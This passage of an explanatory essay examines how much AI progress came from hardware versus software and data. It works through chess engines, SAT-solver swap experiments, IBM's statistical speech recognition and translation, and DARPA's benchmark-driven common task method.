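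Both booms relied on specialised hardware. Lisp machine makers sold few computers, mainly to research laboratories, and could not match the research budgets of companies that made general-purpose computers. Nvidia, by contrast, is now one of the most valuable companies in the world, as Senator notes. A cheaper general-purpose processor is unlikely to overtake its chips the way Sun's workstations overtook Symbolics' machines.

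The owners of the chips still face part of the old risk. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grows 49% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys twice as much computing after about 21 months, so a company that buys hardware too early may have to compete with rivals who paid half as much for the same computing. The sums are also much larger. Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate AI investment at more than $252 billion in 2024. By Bloomberg's count, five companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by October 2026, much of it for data centres.

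So investors could lose heavily even if language models work as well as expected. Senator's own example of an "explosion" is the internet, which transformed the world after many early investors had lost their money.

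## Chess and logic solvers: old programs on new machines

While the market for expert systems rose and fell, chess programs improved steadily. In 1967 MIT's MacHack became the first program to beat a human in an official tournament, and thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess, Sutton's leading example, is one of the few parts of AI where researchers can test claims about hardware directly, because many old programs still run and the Elo rating is a standard measure of players' strength.

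A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points in a series of games. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives the usual ratings as 2200 for a master and 2500 for a grandmaster, and Kasparov's peak as 2851. The best programs are now rated far above 3000.

### How a chess program searches

A traditional chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers, and so on. Each move by one player is a "ply". The program stops at a chosen depth and scores each position with an evaluation function. A simple one gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. The program then works backward using a procedure called minimax, taking the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move.

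With 35 legal moves in each position, a search of six plies ends in 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, positions. Lighthill complained of this combinatorial explosion. Alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers invented independently around 1958, reduces the number of positions searched without changing the result. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees it a score of 3, and then finds a reply to move B that holds it to 2. It can drop B without looking at the other 34 replies, because the opponent will choose that reply or a better one.

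The program saves the most work when it happens to examine the strongest moves first. It then scores only about 86,000 positions at six plies, and each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.9, the square root of 35, instead of 35. As with the blind searches that Lighthill criticised, the extra depth from a faster machine is the logarithm of the speed-up divided by the logarithm of this multiplier.

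| Search method | Multiplier per ply | Extra plies from a 10-fold faster machine | From a 1,000-fold faster machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 35 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Alpha-beta, best case | 5.9 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Recent programs | About 2 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

Recent programs reduce the multiplier to 2 or less with two risky shortcuts. If a move looked poor in an earlier, shallower search, they search it less deeply. They also try letting the opponent move twice in a row, and abandon a line if even that doesn't rescue the opponent. Both shortcuts can cause a program to miss something important, so a 20-ply search of this kind is worth less than a complete 20-ply search.

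Pruning is more valuable on faster hardware, which can search deeper. Perfect alpha-beta pruning cuts the number of positions searched about 18-fold at two plies and about 21,000-fold at six.

### Search depth and playing strength

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much searching deeper improved his chess machine, Belle, by having it play 20-game matches against a copy of itself that searched one ply further. At three plies, for example, Belle scored only four points out of 20 against the four-ply version. According to Regan, Thompson found a steady gain of about 200 Elo points per ply, though a later experiment with Joe Condon showed smaller gains beyond seven plies. At 200 points per ply, Belle would have gained up to 260 points from running ten times faster.

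This is good evidence that more computing power causes better play, because nothing else about the program changed. The size of the effect is less certain because matches between related programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength, as Hippke (2021) notes in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Two versions of the program Stockfish were 631 points apart in its developers' own tests but only 379 points apart on a rating list that included many other programs.

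Robert Hyatt's experience also supports the hardware explanation. Hyatt moved his chess program from a mainframe to a Cray supercomputer in 1981 and won the computer world championship in 1983. In *Hardware vs Software*, a 2009 discussion on the TalkChess forum, he credited the machine and said there had been "no programming breakthroughs". His success shows how much a fast machine could help a chess program, but it is weak evidence about the effect of falling prices, because a Cray was among the most expensive computers in the world.

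By 1990 chess programmers disagreed about how much speed alone would improve their programs. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from self-play matches that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues projected that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, with some lines extended beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3400. In Regan's view, Hsu's later machine, Deep Blue, fell between the two forecasts.

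### Deep Blue

Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that his team initially emphasised speed, and that one of his early goals was to see how a machine like Belle would play if it ran 1,000 times faster. The Deep Blue that played Kasparov in 1997 was a 30-processor IBM supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips. It examined about 200 million positions a second and typically looked six to eight moves ahead for each side.

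By then the team considered speed secondary. Its earlier chip had taken about six months to design, had 36,000 transistors and did little more than generate moves. The new one took over three years and had more than a million transistors, because it also evaluated positions and controlled part of the search. The designers tried to build in every evaluation rule they could find in chess books, and added others to correct known weaknesses of computer players. The rules covered the value of the pieces, their positions, the safety of the king, and tempo (the ability to keep making threats).

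Sutton's account plays down Deep Blue's chess knowledge, but the machine's special hardware reduced the conflict between knowledge and search. In ordinary software, each additional evaluation rule takes time away from search. A specialized chip can calculate many rules at once, so the team could add knowledge without losing much search depth.

The matches don't show which mattered more. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost 3½–2½ in 1997, after IBM revised the chip and upgraded the machine. Regan estimated the quality of play in both matches by comparing each move with the choices of a much stronger modern program. He rated Deep Blue's moves at 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, with margins of error of about 200 points, and Kasparov's at about 2600 both times. Six games per match are too few to show whether the upgrade helped.

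Deep Blue is also a poor example of progress through cheap computing, because IBM spent millions of dollars on a machine to play one opponent, then dismantled it.

### Modern programs on old computers

To find out how much of the later progress came from software, researchers have run new programs at the speed of old machines. In one test, Hippke limited Stockfish 8, released in 2016, to the number of positions that older home computers could have examined under tournament conditions. Its rating was still about 3000 at the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997. It dropped to 2850, roughly Kasparov's level, only at the speed of a 100 MHz 486 from 1994.

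A contributor to *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, another TalkChess thread, similarly estimated that Stockfish 11 would rate 2900–2950 on a 75 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 examines about 6,200 positions a second on that processor, while Deep Blue examined more than 30,000 times as many.

With the right software, a home computer could have matched the world champion three years before a supercomputer did. But programmers of the time may not have been able to write that software. Regan notes that recent programmers set the weights in their evaluation functions through massive testing, which takes far more computing than one tournament game. Stockfish's strength on slow computers therefore comes partly from testing done on fast ones.

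### Old programs on modern computers

In *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver (2014) ran the opposite test after hearing a grandmaster and another strong player argue that programs had improved only because computers had. He put 2014's top program on a smartphone and played it against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop computer that ran about 50 times faster. Each side had 15 minutes a game plus ten seconds a move. The phone won 5–1, with four wins and two draws, which corresponds to a lead of 280 rating points.

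Six games are too few to give a precise rating, and ChessBase, which published the article, also sold Komodo. Silver measured the speed difference between the machines by running Komodo on both, so the figure may overstate how much Shredder gained from the newer hardware. But the result is too one-sided to fit the claim that software had not improved.

Hippke then compared programs further apart in age. Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, played 1,000 games against Stockfish on a modern machine and lost them all. This made the software gap impossible to measure, because a player who always loses could be 1,000 or 2,000 rating points weaker.

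Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good home processor running Stockfish rose only about eightfold. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 38% of the combined gain and software for 62%.

Hippke attributes 30–50% of the improvement to hardware, but the method overstates its share. An eightfold speed-up gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points, and Hippke divided this by the software gain alone, the 379 or 631 points between the two versions on equal hardware. Dividing by the sum of both gains lowers the hardware share to 23–33%. All these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that longer games would give a similar result.

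### Why the period matters

The 2009 TalkChess discussion covered an earlier decade, 1998 to 2008. Hyatt estimated that the best single chip of 2008 ran his program about 200 times as fast as the best chip of 1998, a gain worth about 600 rating points. He later lowered the speedup to 132 times because splitting a search among four processor cores is inefficient, and others preferred 75. Another participant pointed out that Rybka, the leading program of 2008, was rated 622 points above Fritz 5, a 1998 program, on the same hardware. Hyatt objected that the ratings of old and new programs might not be comparable and asked for a direct test.

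| Programs compared | Evidence | Hardware gain | Software gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz 5 (1998) and Rybka (2008) | Speed estimates and rating lists | 75- to 200-fold, worth about 470–600 points | 622 points |
| Deep Shredder 10 (2006) and Komodo 8 (2014) | Six games at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | Not measured | More than 50-fold |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021) | Games of 30 seconds or less | 8-fold | 32-fold |

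Hardware and software contributed roughly equally in the first period, and software contributed clearly more in the last, mainly because processors improved more slowly after 2013. At the participants' rate of 75 points for each doubling of speed, Rybka's lead equalled about a 300-fold speed-up, so software progress had also slowed, but by less.

Faster hardware also appears to matter more in contests between weak programs than between strong ones. In a comment on Christiano (2021), *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Hippke estimated that doubling a program's computing power added about 300 points on a very slow machine but only 30 after ten doublings.

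Christiano suggested separating three sources of progress: bigger computers, better software, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed measuring how little computing a new program needs to beat an old one running on old hardware, and how much an old program needs to beat a new one running on new hardware. Each test gives a ratio of the old program's computing to the new program's. If the ratio is much larger in the second test, many of the software gains appear only on fast machines. No one has yet run both tests on the same pair of programs, so it remains unknown how much chess progress came from software better adapted to bigger computers.

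### AlphaZero and learned evaluation

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which replaced the handwritten evaluation function with a large neural network. For each position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. AlphaZero uses the estimates to decide which line to examine next, so it spends most of its time on a few good moves. It started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the final result and the moves the search had preferred.

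AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, but won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match between them. It evaluated each position more accurately, which more than made up for examining a thousandth as many. AlphaZero still needed a lot of computation. Its network does a great deal of arithmetic to evaluate one position, and DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the training games.

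Training such a program earlier would probably have been harder than running it. Hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type, would rate about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, using roughly twice the computing that Stockfish 8 needed to reach that level. If that is right, a 1997 computer could have run a network good enough to challenge Kasparov. Nielsen's guess that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue is more plausible if 1997 computers also had to train the network.

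Stockfish's developers found a way to use learned evaluation with less computation. Since version 12, in 2020, the program has combined its traditional alpha-beta search with a small neural network that runs on ordinary processors. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. Even this network needs more memory than old machines had. One TalkChess contributor recalled that a typical 486 computer had only 4 to 8 megabytes.

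These networks complicate the swap experiments. Stockfish 13 has one and Stockfish 3 does not, so the 32-fold software gain includes knowledge gained through large amounts of earlier computing. Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge or measure it separately. Endgame tables raise the same problem on a smaller scale. They list perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, take up 140 terabytes and, by Hippke's estimate, add about 50 points.

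### Logic solvers twenty years apart

The cleanest swap experiment outside games concerns the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, such as:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that meet every condition in a problem, or proves that none exist. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations, too many to try them all. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things.

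Solvers of the early 1990s assigned values to variables one at a time and went back when they reached a contradiction. Later solvers also record the cause of the contradiction. If making A true and D false leads to a contradiction, the solver adds the condition "not A or D" so that it never tries that combination again.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old solvers and three new ones on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and on a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems they solved.

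| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The two teams tie at 124 if a problem counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers succeeds.

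Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems, and new solvers on the new computer solved 191, a gain of 138. Changing only the computer adds 27 problems, and changing only the solvers adds 41. The remaining 70, about half of the gain, require both changes. Shapley values, which by convention split this joint gain evenly, attribute 45% of the total gain to hardware and 55% to software.

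Some solvers benefited much more than others from the faster machine. With twenty years of hardware progress, Grasp solved only three more problems, while Siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Christiano wanted to measure this kind of adaptation in chess.

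Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who implemented old and new methods in the same style. On the 2019 computer, his basic backtracking program solved four problems and his program that learns from contradictions solved 98. Because the programmer and the machine were the same, this is strong evidence that the method matters.

The choice of problems probably favoured the newer solvers. Fichte and colleagues used a collection based on competitions in 2009 and 2012, after rejecting a set from the early 1990s because Glucose solved almost every problem in it in under a second. Other choices put the newer hardware at a disadvantage. The researchers tested no solvers that use several processor cores at once, and their memory limit left most of the server's 128 gigabytes unused.

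### Grace's survey of six fields

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) reached a similar conclusion from historical records of SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulation, factoring, mixed integer programming (planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers) and some forms of machine learning. Gains from algorithms were typically 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware typically accounted for between half and two thirds of the combined total. The improvements were mostly small and fairly steady over periods of years.

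In the Stockfish comparison, hardware accounts for less of the progress than that, but the comparison covers the years after Grace's survey, when processors improved more slowly. Grace's fields are also not a random sample. The research group AI Impacts, which summarises the report on its website, notes that mixed integer programming attracted attention because its performance had improved so much. A survey of fields with good records of progress is likely to miss those where researchers had neither a good method nor a reliable way to measure how well a method worked.

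### Why researchers chose chess

Chess became central to AI partly because it had unusually good records. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) examines the common comparison between chess and the fruit fly (*Drosophila*) used in genetics experiments. Researchers usually said they chose chess because it had simple rules and required thought. Ensmenger replies that other games, such as Go, had simple rules too. Chess also offered prestige, a notation that was easy for computers to process, books of recorded games, numerical ratings and an established tournament system. Many early programmers already played it.

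He argues that these advantages steered the field towards search. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon preferred programs that examined only promising moves, as people do, but he also described the exhaustive minimax approach in detail. Minimax was easy to program, worked even when the code had errors and fitted on tiny machines. One 1976 program used only 1,024 bytes. After a program that used minimax and alpha-beta pruning won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

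Ensmenger writes that minimax's performance "scaled linearly" with hardware. The number of positions a program can examine does scale linearly, but search depth grows only with the logarithm of speed. His broader point still holds, since every new machine produced a measurably stronger player. That was valuable in the 1970s, when other AI projects had less to show their sponsors.

He thought the drawback was that computer chess produced stronger players but few new theories of thought or computation. John McCarthy made the same complaint after Deep Blue's victory. He said it was as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, which would mainly have produced "very fast fruit flies".

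Later developments weaken part of this criticism. Search techniques from chess became standard in other fields, and recent chess programs use shortcuts that make their search selective again. Go, which Ensmenger considered a possible alternative to chess, led to new methods. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined neural networks with search to beat the best human players, and AlphaZero then applied that approach to chess.

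But choosing Go in 1970 probably would not have produced those methods much sooner. Go has far more legal moves than chess, so exhaustive search was largely useless, and training AlphaGo's networks took hardware that did not exist until decades later. Researchers who had chosen Go might have made little progress in those years.

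## Speech recognition and translation: data and shared tests

Speech researchers in 1969 had no agreed test of progress, unlike chess programmers, who could measure theirs against rated opponents. That year ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, attacked the speech researchers' field in a letter to an acoustics journal. Liberman's *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of IBM's best-known speech researcher, quotes Pierce's complaint that a typical project was "an experience, not an experiment". Pierce argued that researchers spent a lot of money on an elaborate program, it failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite. He thought a general voice typewriter was impossible unless the machine had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

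### DARPA's speech understanding programme, 1971–1976

DARPA began a five-year speech programme in 1971, with targets from a study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, the original goal was a program that knew 10,000 words and worked over the telephone by 1973. Newell's group thought three years was too short. It proposed 1,000 words, an artificial grammar, a quiet room and a deadline of 1976. The program had to misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences.

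Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the target. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Harpy had a 1,011-word vocabulary for searching a document collection and misinterpreted 5% of sentences. Hearsay-II, from the same university, misinterpreted 16% with the same grammar. KubeDojo reports that two other contractors also missed the target.

Harpy's designers combined every permitted sentence, with its possible pronunciations, into one large network. As the program processed a recording, it followed many paths through the network at once and dropped all but those that scored close to the best. This technique, called beam search, kept the number of paths manageable. The planners had allowed about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech, and Harpy needed about 28 million. On a PDP-10 that ran 0.35 million instructions a second, a three-second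 sentence still took four minutes to process.

Faster hardware alone would not have made Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, more accurate. Dragon searched every path through its network, so it always found the best match its model allowed, yet it got 51% of sentences wrong on average across several tasks. A faster computer would have produced the same answers sooner, and could have reduced the errors only if researchers had used the extra speed to run a better model of speech.

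DARPA did not fund a successor programme, and KubeDojo finds no document that explains why. An archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, lists DARPA's "frustration" with Carnegie Mellon's work, but dates it to 1971–75, before Harpy met the target. Harpy's success was narrow. It involved five speakers, each of whom had to read 20 to 30 sentences to tune the program, and cost about $5 per sentence. But Reddy writes that the programme finished on time and within budget, so a missed goal cannot be why DARPA stopped.

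### IBM's statistical recogniser

IBM started its own speech group in 1972 and soon put Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, in charge. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls a commercial motive for the work. IBM worried that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing.

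Jelinek's group treated speech as a message sent over a noisy channel. A speaker chooses a string of words, W, and the recogniser receives only the sounds, A. It has to find the most probable W given A. By a standard rule of probability:

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the words with the highest P(A | W) × P(W). A sound model estimates P(A | W), the probability that a person saying W would produce these sounds. A language model estimates P(W), the probability that a person would say W.

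Suppose a manager hurriedly dictates "We need four copies". With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Candidate | Sound model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| We need for copies | 0.012 | 0.000002 | 0.000000024 |
| We need four copies | 0.010 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| We need more copies | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |

The word "for" ranks highest under the sound model alone, and "more" under the language model alone. Combining the two models puts "four" first, with a probability of about 60% if these are the only candidates.

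IBM used hidden Markov models for the sound model. These represent a word as a chain of hidden states, roughly one for each part of the word. Each state has a probability of producing each possible sound and a probability of moving to the next state, so a drawn-out vowel keeps the model in one state for longer. Training adjusts these probabilities to fit recordings whose words the researchers know.

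The language model predicted each word from the two before it. If "we need" occurs 500 times in the training text and "more" follows it 20 times, the estimated probability of "more" is 4%. But a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and a million words of text can contain fewer than one in 100,000 of them. Any sequence that was missing from the text would get a probability of zero, and the recogniser could never choose it. IBM therefore blended three estimates:

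P(word) = λ₃ × (frequency after the last two words) + λ₂ × (frequency after the last word) + λ₁ × (overall frequency)

The weights, λ, add up to 1. Suppose "we need four" never occurs in the training text, but "four" follows "need" 0.5% of the time and makes up 0.1% of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimated probability of "four" after "we need" is 0 + 0.0015 + 0.0001, or 0.16%.

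Blending also answers an objection to statistical models that the linguist Noam Chomsky raised in 1957. He observed that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English, and argued that a statistical model would have to rule out both on the same grounds, although only the first is grammatical. Liberman thinks the argument did a lot to discredit statistical models of language, and notes that Fernando Pereira later showed it was wrong. A model that falls back on shorter sequences can give the two sentences different probabilities without having seen either.

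IBM took its training text from its own internal correspondence. By 1984 its Tangora system could transcribe sentences from these documents in close to real time if users trained it on their own voices and paused between words. KubeDojo describes a later slide by Jelinek in which accuracy with the same kind of pronunciation dictionary rose from 35% when experts estimated the probabilities to 75% when a program estimated them from recordings. The slide leaves out most details of the experiment, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

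The group also introduced perplexity, a measure of how hard a recognition task is. It is 2^H, where H is the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits. If a grammar always leaves four equally likely next words, H is 2 and the perplexity is 4, even if the vocabulary has 1,000 words. Jelinek put the perplexity of DARPA's task at about 2 and that of IBM's first task at about 7. However, he may have misremembered DARPA's rival programme. He describes questions about naval ships, while Reddy describes document searches. Jelinek also calls Dragon the best system, although Harpy was the one that met the target.

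### Translation from parliamentary records

In 1987 Jelinek's group applied the same formula to translation from French. For a French sentence F, the program looked for the English sentence E with the highest P(F | E) × P(E), as if the writer had thought in English and the words had come out in French. This split makes each part easier. "I have hunger" matches "J'ai faim" word for word, but "I am hungry" is much more common in English, so the language model can correct an overly literal translation.

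None of the researchers spoke French when they began. Their program learned from Hansard, the record of the Canadian parliament, which exists in English and French. Because "Chambre" and "House" keep turning up together in its paired sentences, a program can learn that "Chambre" usually means "House", even though a dictionary might put "room" first.

They submitted their first results to a computational linguistics conference in 1988. An anonymous reviewer rejected the paper and wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". In *Divination Engines*, Xiaochang Li, a historian of language technology at Stanford University, explains that translation caused more controversy than speech recognition because it deals with meaning. Researchers could excuse a speech recogniser's lack of linguistic knowledge on the grounds that processing sound was an engineering problem, which Li calls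 the "alibi of acoustics" (quoted in Green (2026), a review of the book).

IBM's program translated texts without trying to understand them. This made the approach worth pursuing, but it did not disprove Victor Yngve's earlier view that a good translator must understand the text. In 2009, Jelinek considered both speech recognition and translation far from solved.

### Which came first, the data or the methods?

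Statistical prediction of text is older than the computer. Li, in an excerpt from *Divination Engines*, traces it to the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who tested his theory in 1913 on sequences of letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, note that hidden Markov models existed in the 1960s, when computers were too slow and digital data too scarce to train large ones. This supports the hardware explanation only in part, because training large models required more data as well as faster computers.

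Li finds that IBM adopted statistical methods while computer-readable text was still scarce, and that the methods then created demand for data. She attributes the choice partly to IBM's interest in selling more powerful computers, which matches Jelinek's recollection. On this account, IBM's expectation of cheap computing influenced the research before cheap computing or plentiful data was available.

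Much of the data that later researchers used existed because an institution had paid for it. In 1987 IBM commissioned the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of a large number of English sentences. Jelinek wanted quantity above all, and he preferred ordinary native speakers to linguists because he thought their mistakes would cancel out. In the same year he asked DARPA to support a national collection of language data, which led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) write in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the consortium opened in 1992 because limited access to data was holding back research.

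### The common task method

IBM's own money kept its statistical work going while DARPA stayed out of speech recognition. The agency returned in the mid-1980s with a new way of running research. Liberman credits the programme manager Charles Wayne, while Koch and Peterson say that his colleague Allen Sears proposed the idea in 1985 and Wayne organised the first competition in 1987. The common task method works as follows:

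1. The sponsor defines a task, such as transcribing spoken sentences about a particular subject.
2. All the teams receive the same training data.
3. The organisers keep a separate set of test examples hidden until the programs are ready.
4. They score every program with the same automatic measure.
5. The teams explain their methods to one another and compete again, usually with new test data.

The test set has to be hidden because a program could otherwise get a perfect score by memorising the answers. For speech, the usual measure is the word error rate:

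word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / number of words actually spoken

If someone says "We need four copies today" and the program writes "We need for copies", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate is 2/5, or 40%.

DARPA didn't invent benchmarks or the idea of public data. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s, and Newell's group had called for public data in 1971. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA contributed the authority and money to make the practice normal in AI.

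Koch and Peterson report that the 1987 contest had two entrants, a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. BBN's program won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the hidden Markov model beat the rule-based approach decisively. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the language researcher Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and feeling sure that his approach could not be useful. Moore began to change his mind about five years later, when he and Jelinek met often at DARPA meetings and at conferences.

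### Why funders trusted it

Before the competitions, DARPA's managers had few ways to judge the work they paid for. One manager assessed projects by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" during presentations, according to a passage Koch and Peterson quote from Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing. Pierce had accused speech researchers of attracting money with glamour and deceit, and Liberman thinks DARPA adopted the common task method mainly to reassure people who agreed with Pierce. Under that method, a persuasive presentation could not lower a team's error rate on recordings the team had never heard.

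Liberman considers the effect on funding perhaps the most important benefit. Regular testing showed that programs were improving gradually, which helped justify decades of steady funding even though no hugely successful product had appeared. Small improvements to algorithms could then accumulate. New teams could also enter more easily because the organisers supplied the task and the data. Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten.

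Liberman took part in these events and helped to build the shared data collections, so he is not a neutral witness. He also gives no budget figures. But DARPA extended the method to translation, text retrieval, summarisation and other problems, which it probably would not have done if its managers had found the scores useless.

KubeDojo reports that one of the 39 papers at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 1990 conference used statistical methods, compared with 48 of 62 in 2003. Li argues that statistical programs had an advantage beyond their accuracy, because they were "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively". A program that produces a transcript is easy to score automatically, but a theory of why a sentence is ambiguous is not, so researchers working on such theories had less to show a sponsor who wanted numbers.

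### More data or better algorithms?

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research compared the effects of more training data and different learning methods in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). They had programs choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", using the surrounding text. Nobody has to label examples for this task, because well-edited text already contains the right answers. Researchers had usually trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill trained four learning methods on up to a billion words and tested them on separate newspaper text.

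All four methods kept improving as the amount of text grew, roughly in line with its logarithm. The gains from extra data were much larger than the differences between methods. With more text, the methods' mistakes also overlapped more, so combining their answers by vote helped less. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided their time and money between developing algorithms and collecting text.

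Their experiment is good evidence that data was a bottleneck for this task, because they changed the amount of text and kept the methods the same. It is a favourable case, however, because the answers did not have to be labelled by hand. Improvement was logarithmic, so each equal gain required multiplying the text by the same factor, which would be impractical if people had to mark up every sentence. The experiment also tested only four fairly simple methods, so it does not show what a better one could have done with a billion words.

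Alexander Wissner-Gross made a much broader claim in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay on the website Edge. He suggested that suitable datasets, rather than algorithms, had been the limiting factor in many major AI breakthroughs. His evidence was the time between the appearance of each algorithm or dataset and the breakthrough that used it.

| Breakthrough | Algorithm | Delay | Dataset | Delay |
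|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 years | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 years |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 years | 1.8 trillion words and other units of text | Same year |
| IBM's quiz program Watson, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 years | 8.6 million documents | 1 year |
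| Google's image-recognition network GoogLeNet, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 years | ImageNet | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 years | More than 50 Atari games | 2 years |

The average delay is about 18 years for algorithms and less than three for datasets. But Wissner-Gross drew the cases from the "most publicized" advances of the previous thirty years and gave no rule for choosing among them. The list contains only successes, so it cannot show how often a good new dataset led to nothing. One success is also doubtful, because Wissner-Gross says speech recognition reached human level on spontaneous speech in 1994, but Jelinek called it unsolved fifteen years later.

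The choice of dates also favours the hypothesis. Wissner-Gross dates algorithms from an early predecessor but often dates datasets from their latest version. Watson's documents included Wikipedia, which was ten years old in 2011, and IBM had used Hansard for statistical translation 18 years before Google's breakthrough. Using those earlier dates raises the average delay for datasets to about seven years. GoogLeNet's particular design was new in 2014, and DeepMind first described its Atari player in 2013. Dating those two algorithms from those years cuts the average delay for algorithms to ten and a half years. With both changes, the average delay for algorithms is about one and a half times that for datasets, instead of six times.

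Some short delays were almost inevitable, because a program cannot set a record on a test before the test exists, and researchers tend to move to a new test when the old one becomes too easy. The Atari games were as much a test as a dataset, since the program generated its own experience by playing them. The same reasoning would also make hardware look like the limiting factor, because Deep Blue's chess chips were new in 1997 and so had a shorter delay than the grandmaster games. The machine also depended far more on the chips than on the games.

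Wissner-Gross may still be right about some cases. Translation is the most plausible case, because a language model improves as it counts more text. Experiments like Banko and Brill's are much better evidence than a list of dates.

### Did shared tests make AI too narrow?

Koch and Peterson argue that shared tests, or benchmarks, prepared AI for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. They interviewed 45 people and analysed about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. In their account, early AI had rival schools with no agreed way to settle disputes, until benchmarks made predictive accuracy the main standard. When faster chips and bigger datasets made large neural networks the most accurate programs, researchers across the field could see this in the scores and quickly switch to the new approach.

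Koch and Peterson think the same standard then narrowed the field. A researcher who needs a record score to publish is safest making a small change to the method that already holds the record. Large technology companies reinforced this habit, because they had the data and computers to enlarge neural networks and little reason to pay for riskier ideas. Papers on neural networks multiplied after 2013, while the number on several rival methods stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture". As an example, they say that tables reporting only accuracy have largely replaced learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so favor methods that need little data.

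*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a retitled version of the study, adds that neural networks made benchmarks harder to replace. Researchers can't easily explain how a large network reaches its answers, so they have little to judge it by except its scores.

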